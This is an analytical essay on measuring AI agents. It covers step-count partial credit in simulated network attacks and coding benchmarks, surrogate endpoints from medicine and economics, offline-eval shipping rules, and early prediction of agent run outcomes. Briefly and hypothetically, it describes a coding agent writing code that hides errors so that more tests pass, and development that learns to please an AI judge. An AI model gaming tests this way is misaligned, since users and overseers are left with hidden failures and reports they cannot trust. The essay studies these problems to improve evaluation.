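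The expert method did far worse, with an average estimate of about 3%. Its factor for each step can never exceed 1/2, even when every action the model might take would work. One task was to submit a number, double it, and repeat until there were eight submissions. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, or (1/2)^8. Adding trivial steps to a task would lower the estimate further without making the task harder. The method would avoid this particular error if it counted how many of the proposed actions would make progress instead of noting the position of the first one that would.

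Both methods therefore underestimated the agents' capabilities, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. The size of the error for rare successes is less clear, because the agents solved nine of the ten tasks at least a quarter of the time.

### Did step counts foretell a complete network attack?

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, and divided it into 32 steps. No model could finish the task when AISI began counting completed steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

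Later models did complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed every step in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

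The step counts had shown that models were improving while the completion rate was stuck at zero, but they were a poor guide to when a model would finish. At 10 million tokens, the average had risen by 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 steps a month. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 was still 16 steps short, and closing that gap at the same pace would take three years. Projecting exponential growth works better. The average had doubled about every seven months, so it would reach 32 steps around September 2026. But both projections estimate when the average run will finish, and the first complete run comes sooner because runs vary. The best run, which completed 22 steps, was therefore a better warning than any average.

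The formula for equally hard steps can also turn these averages into completion rates. An average of 16 steps out of 32 implies a 95.4% chance of passing each step and a completion rate of 22%. An average of 22 steps implies 97.6% and 46%. Opus 4.6 actually finished none of its 10 runs, and the first version of Mythos Preview finished 3. Neither result would be very surprising by chance, but both are below the forecast, which is what one would expect if the later steps are harder. (The runs also stopped at a token limit, so some might have got further with more.)

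AISI's estimates of human effort support the same conclusion. The best early run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack (43%). The completed steps would take an average of about 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each.

The step counts were less predictive of later success on AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the early study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview could not finish the simulation in April, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

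By December 2026, AISI had a harder simulation with stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The designers had not deliberately built a route through this network, and the models found their own. A list of steps written in advance would be hard to apply to such a task because agents can take routes the list doesn't cover, as happened when the milestone estimates failed.

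### Hard steps at the end

An agent can have high average progress and still rarely finish. Suppose it passes each of nine easy steps 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time. Its mean progress is 87%, but it finishes 9% of its runs. If all ten steps were equally hard, the same mean progress would imply a completion rate of 76%. The average is the same in both cases, so an observer also needs the pass rate for each step.

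Weighting steps by how long they take people is better than counting them equally, as the 22-step run shows, but human time is only a rough guide to what AI models find hard. Pass rates from earlier runs of similar agents would be a better basis for the weights, if any of those runs reached the final steps.

### Later work that damages earlier work

A step count also assumes that completed steps stay completed and leave the agent in a good position for the next one. In software, neither is certain. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has agents write programs and then repeatedly extend their own code. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, and later for another three. An agent that designs its first version for Python alone may pass every test at that stage and score the same as one that allowed for other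 languages, but it will have to rewrite much of the program later.

The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and none of the 15 models tested solved a whole problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best strict result, which depends on how much each checkpoint has to include:

- It passed the tests of the main requested features at 66.8% of checkpoints.
- It passed all the tests of the new work at 28.1%.
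- It passed those and all the tests from earlier checkpoints at 14.8%.

Across models, the share of checkpoints that passed the tests of the main features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Orlanski and colleagues also found that in 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in parts of the code that were already complicated. Asking for cleaner code improved the first versions but did not stop the decline. The later checkpoints may simply have been harder, though, and the experiment did not test whether an agent given sound code halfway through would do better.

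Cuadron and Gupta (2026) made that comparison in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They took 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of real Python projects and gave them to ten models. Each request began in a fresh conversation, with the code the previous request had left. Hidden tests, whose results the models never saw, checked the old work as well as the new.

In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, later work broke a test that had passed, and most of the damage was to the agent's own earlier work. Agents later repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests. If an agent completes 15 requests but breaks three of them along the way, a running count would be 15, although only 12 still work. An evaluator can avoid this error by rerunning all earlier tests after each request and counting those that still pass.

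Mistakes also made later requests harder. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests when no earlier requests were failing, but 61.1% when three or more were. Part of that gap arises because hard requests tend to come together. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the original developers' code, where the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code with an undetected mistake. The damage came from undetected mistakes and had little to do with who wrote the code, since an agent's own code was nearly as good a base as human code when it had passed all its tests, with an average difference of about one percentage point.

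The results for the strongest and weakest models show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 66.2% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Chains with everything working at the end | 39.2% | 66.7% | 1.7 |
| Chains with no failure at any point | 27.5% | 55.8% | 2.0 |

As in the ten-step example, the same improvement looks larger on the measures that require more. But the simple formula, 84% multiplied by itself twenty times, gives 3%, far below the 55.8% of chains that Opus 5.5 completed without a failure. Failures were concentrated in a minority of chains, partly because one mistake led to others and partly because some chains were hard for every model. On the models' first attempts, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten and another 16% by none. Treating steps as independent and equally hard therefore made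 the forecast too low for these chains and too high for the network attack.

Checking work partway through can change the result as well as measure it. When someone told the agent that a request had failed, without saying why, and let it try one repair, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Once the agent had repaired the mistake, it did as well on the next request as if it had never made the mistake. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a test passed and then broke. Other models could not replace the hidden tests, because they were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of work was correct. An evaluator who lets a model award milestone points by reading the code may therefore be adding mostly noise.

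### Comparing and diagnosing agents

The strongest argument for partial credit is that it can rank agents and locate their weaknesses, which is easier than forecasting completion. Ranking the ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's study by requests completed gives almost the same order as ranking them by chains completed. Only four models change places, all within 1.2 points of each other on chains. A team choosing between models could have used either ranking. But the team would still have needed some finished chains for comparison to forecast how many chains a model would finish.

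Short tests can also be better for ranking models than for forecasting their scores. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues found that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench. Their predictions of the SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

Partial credit can even rank models wrongly if it rewards something other than what completion requires. In SlopCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the tests of the main features at 65.8% of checkpoints and GLM 5.1 at 40.3%. When earlier work also had to keep functioning, GLM 5.1 was marginally ahead, at 9.7% against 8.2%. That difference of three checkpoints is probably not meaningful, but Opus 4.7's large lead on the easier measure had disappeared.

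Knowing where the runs stopped helps diagnose failures, but an average hides this. When Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower in April, AISI could see that it had got stuck in the parts of the simulation that involved ordinary IT systems. The failure was therefore little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, which it had not had a proper chance to try.

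## Short-term measures that stand in for long-term outcomes

A surrogate is an early measure that people often use in place of the final outcome. Unlike a milestone, it isn't part of the task itself. Doctors use tumour size in place of survival, schools use test scores in place of later earnings, and software teams use passing tests in place of working software. People usually choose a surrogate because it has correlated with the outcome in the past, but a 1989 trial of heart drugs showed that this is a weak reason to rely on it.

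### The heart drugs that raised deaths

After a heart attack, patients whose hearts often produce extra, early beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six early beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first looked for a drug that suppressed the beats in each patient. They found one for 1,727 patients (75%) and randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo.

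The surrogate measure had therefore already improved in every patient who entered the comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

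The result applies to these drugs in these patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended it too readily to people with other heart conditions, who were not in the trial.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measure should count as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, this essentially requires two things:

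P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The equation means that once someone knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to their forecast of the outcome. The inequality means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. (Prentice states both in terms of death rates over time, with S as the surrogate's whole history.)

Early heartbeats satisfied the inequality, which is easy to do. The equation is much harder to satisfy because the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. In CAST, the drugs reduced early beats, and fewer early beats were associated with fewer deaths. If patients with the same number of early beats had faced the same risk on the drug as on placebo, the drug group should have had fewer deaths. It had more, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that early beats did not capture.

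A surrogate can also be valid for one treatment but not another, and none is valid for every treatment. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

A surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considers using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer in place of deaths to compare screening programmes. The definition has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, but strict enough that women who meet it face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Checking either condition requires data on screening, diagnoses and deaths for the same women, so researchers have to wait for the deaths in at least one study.

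### How a better surrogate can go with a worse outcome

CAST is the usual example of the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. One is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a coding agent told to pass more tests may write code that hides errors. More tests then pass, but users are left with failures they cannot see.

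A short-term measure, or surrogate, may correlate with a long-term outcome only because both have the same cause. For example, careful programmers may write both detailed comments and sound code. Telling an AI agent to write more comments would then improve the surrogate, but the code would get better or worse only through side effects of the instruction.

A surrogate can mislead when the treatment changes it mainly in people whose long-term outcome doesn't depend on it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can happen to a subscription service. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 users will stay whatever happens, and 200 are thinking of leaving. A new feature adds three hours of use a month for each loyal user and takes away one hour for each wavering user. Average use rises by 2.2 hours, but if each lost hour makes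 a wavering user 10 percentage points more likely to cancel, the service can expect to lose 20 more subscribers.

The average of a short-term measure can rise while the long-term outcome gets worse, even when Prentice's conditions hold. Suppose a software repair works only if it passes all ten tests. The old agent passes all ten in half of its runs and none in the other half, while the new agent passes nine every time. The number of passes fully determines whether the repair works, so once that number is known, it doesn't matter which agent did the work. Yet with the new agent, the average rises from five passes to nine and the success rate falls from 50% to zero.

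### Combining several measures into an index

The error in the last example disappears if the observer converts each run's score into a predicted outcome before averaging. Ten passes predict success and nine predict failure, so the average prediction is 50% for the old agent and zero for the new one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, apply the same step to several short-term measures at once. They use old data, in which the long-term outcome is known, to estimate

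index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where S is the set of short-term measures and X is what was known about each person beforehand. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment whose long-term outcome is still unknown:

estimated effect = average index with treatment − average index without treatment

If the index is a weighted sum of the short-term measures, the estimated long-term effect is the treatment's effect on each measure multiplied by that measure's weight, then added together. Suppose past school records show that each extra point in mathematics predicts a graduation rate 0.3 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts one 0.5 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2 percentage points.

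The estimate is right under three assumptions:

- **Unconfounded treatment:** the people who got the treatment are comparable with those who didn't, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy:** the short-term measures together satisfy Prentice's equation.
- **Comparability:** people with the same short-term measures and background have the same expected outcome in the old data as in the new experiment.

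Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because a treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome without affecting any of them. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on informative advertisements have usually led to purchases, so an index based on clicks alone overrates a clickbait advertisement whose clicks don't lead to purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would capture much of the difference between the two kinds of advertisement. But researchers can't test the assumptions with the old data and the new experiment alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

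Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a finished experiment. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in California assigned welfare recipients to a job assistance programme or a control group, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover this figure from its early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. They estimated the index using data from three other sites, ignoring who had received the programme there.

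| Quarters observed | Average employment effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Carrying the early effect forward is the same method as a run-rate projection. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls a short-run effect used this way an "autosurrogate". The method failed here because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. After six quarters, the projected effect was almost twice the true effect, while the index was within half a point of it.

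The assumptions could also be checked against the full records. Among people with the same short-term measures after one quarter, later employment was 5.2 points higher in the programme group than in the control group, so surrogacy clearly failed. After six quarters the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even at six quarters, when employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere. This gap does little harm if it is the same in both groups, because it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

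This is good evidence that the method can work, but it took nine years to learn that six quarters of data were enough. An analyst who had stopped at three quarters would have reported an effect of 4.2 points, with a small standard error and no indication that three quarters were too few. Without assuming surrogacy, even six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later users can rely on tested ones.

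Companies have run similar checks. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from an index of short-term measures became indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone had no detectable benefit. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reanalyzed 200 Netflix experiments and concluded that such an index detected enough of the worthwhile changes to make shorter, more frequent experiments the better policy.

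### Validity across people and validity across changes

Teams that build AI products often can't use Prentice's equation, because they never observe the surrogate and the outcome in the same case. Suppose a company runs an AI agent for customer support. It can score the agent's replies to a fixed set of sample tickets offline, and it can count how many real customers come back with the same problem, but these are different conversations. Each change to the agent still has an effect on the offline score and an effect on customers. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team can release changes based on offline scores alone only if the effect on the score has predicted the effect on customers across many comparable changes. This property is called trial-level surrogacy, because in medicine each trial supplies one pair of effects.

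Schultzberg proves that neither kind of validity implies the other. If every change to the support agent affects customers only through the politeness of its replies, Prentice's equation holds within each change. But if extra politeness pleases customers after half of the changes and annoys them after the other half, a rise in politeness doesn't help predict whether the next change will help. Conversely, if every change raises the score and customer satisfaction by the same amount, while both also vary between customers for unrelated reasons, the effect on the score predicts the effect on satisfaction exactly. But Prentice's equation fails, because one customer's score is only a noisy sign of the improvement, so knowing which version the customer used still helps forecast their satisfaction.

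An offline score may agree with human graders about individual replies, or rank models in the same order as their users do, and still not predict the effect of a small change to one product. Both kinds of agreement are common arguments for trusting such a score. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes in which the score has no predictive value within either group, but pooling them gives an R² of 0.81, meaning that a straight line based on the score explains 81% of the variation in outcomes. This can happen if one group, such as moves to a better model, has high scores and good outcomes while the other has low scores and bad outcomes. That pattern doesn't help a team choose between two edits to a prompt.

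### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns past pairs of effects into a rule with three decisions. The team releases a change ("ship") if the chance that it fails to help customers is at most 10%, and drops it ("kill") if the chance that it helps is at most 10%. Otherwise, the team runs an A/B test, which assigns real users at random to the old or new version.

In his main example, past changes raised the offline score by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and raised the share of tickets resolved by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true R² between the two effects is 0.6, and the offline measurement has a standard error of 1 point. If both effects follow a normal distribution, a change with a measured score gain of x has

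predicted effect on tickets resolved = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. A score gain of 2 points predicts a benefit of 0.19 points, with a 19% chance of no benefit or harm, so the team should run an A/B test. A gain of 4 points lowers that chance to 4%, so the team can ship. The exact cut-offs are 2.94 points for shipping and −3.02 for killing.

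Even with an R² of 0.6, which is a strong relationship, this rule ships 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so the other 80% still need an A/B test. The rule would decide 43% of changes without a test if the R² were 0.9, and only 3% if it were 0.3.

A team that estimates R² from its own records will usually get a figure that is too low, because chance errors in both measurements blur the relationship. In the example, the offline effects have a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, so 4/5 = 0.8 of the observed variation is real. The effects on customers have a true variance of 0.09 and an equal error variance, so half is real. The observed R² is therefore

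0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Measurement error can lower R², so the team might discard a useful score. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² removes most of this bias, provided the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the team scores the same conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, the errors may be correlated and make the relationship look stronger than it is. With an error correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² in Schultzberg's simulation was 0.98, and using the rule led to shipping more than twice as many changes that didn't help.

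Many teams use an AI model as the judge that scores replies, and its mistakes can be worse than noise. Suppose the old version of the support agent gives good replies 63% of the time and the new version 65%. The judge recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because it dislikes the new style. It also wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. The pass rates are then:

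- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Scoring more replies would only make the team surer of the wrong answer. If the judge had recognised 90% of good replies from both versions, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points, too small but in the right direction. To detect the problem, people have to grade a sample of replies from both versions and compare the judge's accuracy on each.

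Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 headline changes from the archive of Upworthy, a website that ran A/B tests on its headlines. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The score gain required for shipping was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. A vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one, so the result is little evidence against AI judges in general. It does show that the rule can prevent people from shipping changes on the basis of a useless surrogate.

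### Why a rule in use hides its own failure

After a team adopts the rule, it no longer has A/B results for changes of every kind, only for those with middling scores. If large score gains stop helping customers, the harm comes from changes that the team ships without an experiment, so the remaining A/B tests may look much the same as before.

A judge's scores could stop tracking customer benefit if developers learn to please the judge. Schultzberg simulated this by making true score gains above 2 points start to reduce the benefit to customers. In each period, the team considered 150 changes and shipped about 19. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose to 31%, or roughly six per period, about three times the promised limit. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

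The remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. The sample has to be random for the same reason that an evaluator should choose at random which agent runs to continue to a larger token budget. When the simulated team audited 40% of its releases this way, or about eight per period, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after the problem began. A lower audit rate would also work, but more slowly. The audits don't have to delay a release, since the team can ship the change to most users while a small group stays on the old version.

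Audits also help when developers keep editing a change until its score just clears the cut-off, a problem similar to checking a trial's results repeatedly. Shipped changes then cluster near the cut-off, where the risk is highest, and their average failure rate rises towards the limit.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge each proposed change into its main code. METR has twice compared this decision with automated test results. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test. Those four would have needed about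 26 minutes of further work each, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function.

Changes that passed the tests were closer to finished. The average repair time was 42 minutes across all 15 changes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. But missing tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting were about as common among the changes that passed as among those that failed, so the test results were little help in predicting these problems.

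In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The five models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. To see how consistent such reviews are, METR also showed them 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

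Some changes were rejected only for poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the original problem. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. The gap therefore measures how far a test score overstates finished work, and is weaker evidence of what an agent could achieve with feedback. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap for current agents may be quite different.

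The tests were much more reliable when they rejected a change than when they accepted one. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one. That may not hold for other benchmarks, because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, since developers write them to check one solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended abandoning the benchmark for a different reason, contamination: models may have seen its tasks or answers in training. A model that remembers an answer can pass the tests without the skill to solve a new problem, so scores are no longer comparable.

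Acceptance by maintainers is itself a surrogate for useful software. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked.

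Merge decisions also depend on factors other than quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes involving agents and found that workflow and timing explained some of the rejections. Merge rates vary by type of work, too. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), maintainers merged 61% of the documentation changes by GitHub's Copilot but 27% of its performance changes. An agent that mostly writes documentation could therefore have a higher merge rate than a better agent that mostly works on performance.

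### When a test suite is a good surrogate

A test suite can overstate every agent's success and still be useful for comparing agents. Suppose agent A passes the tests on 70% of tasks and agent B on 60%. If maintainers would accept half of each agent's passing work, they would accept A's work on 35% of all tasks and B's on 30%, so the agent with the higher test score is also the better one. If they would accept 40% of A's passing work and 60% of B's, the rates become 28% and 36%, and B is better despite its lower test score.

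Applying Prentice's equation here means checking whether it still matters which agent wrote a change once the change has passed the tests. In METR's comparison it probably did, because GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. Tests alone were therefore a poor basis for choosing between GPT-5 and those models for work that needed maintainers' approval. They would be a better basis for choosing an agent to write a single-use script, since style and documentation hardly matter there.

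Tests are most trustworthy when they cover what users need, including functions that worked before the change, when they accept any correct solution, and when the agent has not seen them or their answers. To compare agents, the tests must also detect the ways the agents differ. Two versions of one agent that differ only in how they search for faulty code probably meet this condition. A version trained to pass tests may not, because the training can change how well passing tests indicates that the code meets users' needs.

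When tests miss something important, a team can combine them with other early measures, such as style checks and a short human review, and use past changes to learn how much weight to give each. The team should still send a random sample of passing changes to its maintainers for full review, and check some of those again after a month in use.

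## Predicting a run's result from its first steps

A surrogate index uses old cases to set the weight of each short-term measure. The same approach works within a single run. A program can learn from thousands of finished runs which early behaviour usually came before success or failure, then forecast the result of a new run while the agent is still working.

### How EarlyEval stops a run

*EarlyEval* applies this idea to make benchmarks cheaper to run. In one of its examples, a 45-step run, an agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. The agent reproduced the bug by step 20 and fixed it with a one-line edit at step 23. It spent the remaining 22 steps on further tests and did not change the source code again, so someone who knew the correct solution could have recorded a success after about half the steps.

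The program learns from other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark. It turns each run into partial runs, one ending at each step, and labels them all with the run's final result. It then calculates about 500 features for each partial run. Some describe the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it has read, when it first ran a test and whether it keeps repeating a command. Others summarise the wording of the task, the agent's actions and the responses it got. If the benchmark publishes a human solution, the program also measures how much the agent's work overlaps with it.

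Two classifiers, each built from many small decision trees, use these features. One estimates the probability of success and the other the probability of failure. After every step of a new run, the program compares both probabilities with a threshold, such as 95%. If either reaches it, the program stops the run and records the predicted result as the score.

The researchers tested *EarlyEval* on more than 21,000 runs, each time leaving the agent under test out of the training data. On TerminalBench they also left out every agent that used the same model, or every agent that used the same scaffold (the software around the model):

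| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26% | 1.1 |
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 90% | 23% | 0.9 |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 90% | 25% | 2.1 |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar scaffold | 85% | 18% | 2.0 |

Between 89% and 97% of the predictions were right. On SWE-bench Verified, the program stopped 35% of runs and was right about 95% of those, so it mislabelled fewer than 2% of all runs. Some of those errors cancelled out, and the ranking of the 16 agents barely changed. Lowering the threshold to 75% would save 63% of the steps but raise the average error to 4.1 points.

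Predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. With an unfamiliar scaffold on TerminalBench, 92% of the failure predictions were right, but only 69% of the success predictions were. On Toolathlon, the success classifier almost never reached 90%.

The program also tends to underrate the best agents. On Toolathlon, the top three lost 1.2 to 2.2 points, against an average of 0.9 across all 22. This is probably because the failure classifier learned mostly from weaker agents, and a strong agent sometimes recovers from situations where the others failed. The problem would be worst for a team testing a model better than all its predecessors. *EarlyEval* recommends the method for comparing versions during development, and full runs for published scores.

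### Probes and comparisons within a task

Another source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it produces text. A probe is a simple formula trained to estimate some property from these numbers. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, after each of the first six rounds of a run, whether the run would fail. They used three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game and a simulated online shop.

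Stopping a run early can end one that would have succeeded, so their method has the user set a recall target. A target of 90% means that 90% of the runs that would have succeeded must survive all six checks. The losses can add up, because two checks that each let through 98% of the good runs may together stop 4% of them. The program therefore searches for the combination of six thresholds that saves the most text while meeting the overall target. With a 90% target, it saved between 25% and 60% of the text the agents would have generated, depending on the model and the environment.

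Even with a 90% target, a good agent that would have succeeded in 60 of 100 runs may succeed in only 54. Stricter targets need more evidence. To certify with 95% confidence that at least 99% of good runs survive, an evaluator needs 299 successful runs with no false alarms, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%.

Gill and colleagues built a model called Precog-RM, which compares runs of the same task. It turns each action and response into a list of numbers, then combines these lists into a single position for the whole run. In training, it learns to place successful and failed runs of a task far apart. For a new task, it needs a few finished runs with known results. It averages the positions of the successes and failures separately, then judges a new run by which average it is closer to.

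A version for unfinished runs stops a run only when it is at least 90% confident in its forecast. On a customer-service benchmark, it stopped 45% of runs, was right 84% of the time, and saved 20% of all steps. On a function-calling benchmark, it stopped 37% of runs, was right 90% of the time, and saved 16% of steps. Its forecasts on a medical benchmark were close to chance, though it also stopped far fewer runs there.

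### Stated confidence and changes of direction

Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the share of runs that fail, so researchers usually compare predictors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

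The simplest predictor is the agent's own confidence that it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks. They tested five open-weight models: two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The 646 questions came from three benchmarks of hard-to-find facts and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models assigned to the words they generated.

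At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone. A live monitor also could not identify the halfway point during a run.

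Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It changed its approach twice before finding the right man, so its early confidence applied to searches it had since abandoned.

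The researchers counted switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, one of the benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. This suggests that confidence becomes more informative once the switching stops, but the last switch often comes late, and confidence might have become more informative near the end anyway.

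Results on TerminalBench, a different kind of task, support the explanation. Agents switched less often there, where their commands change files and an early choice is harder to abandon. The confidence they stated halfway through a run predicted its result with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Command-line work also gives agents error messages to learn from, so less switching may not fully explain these scores.

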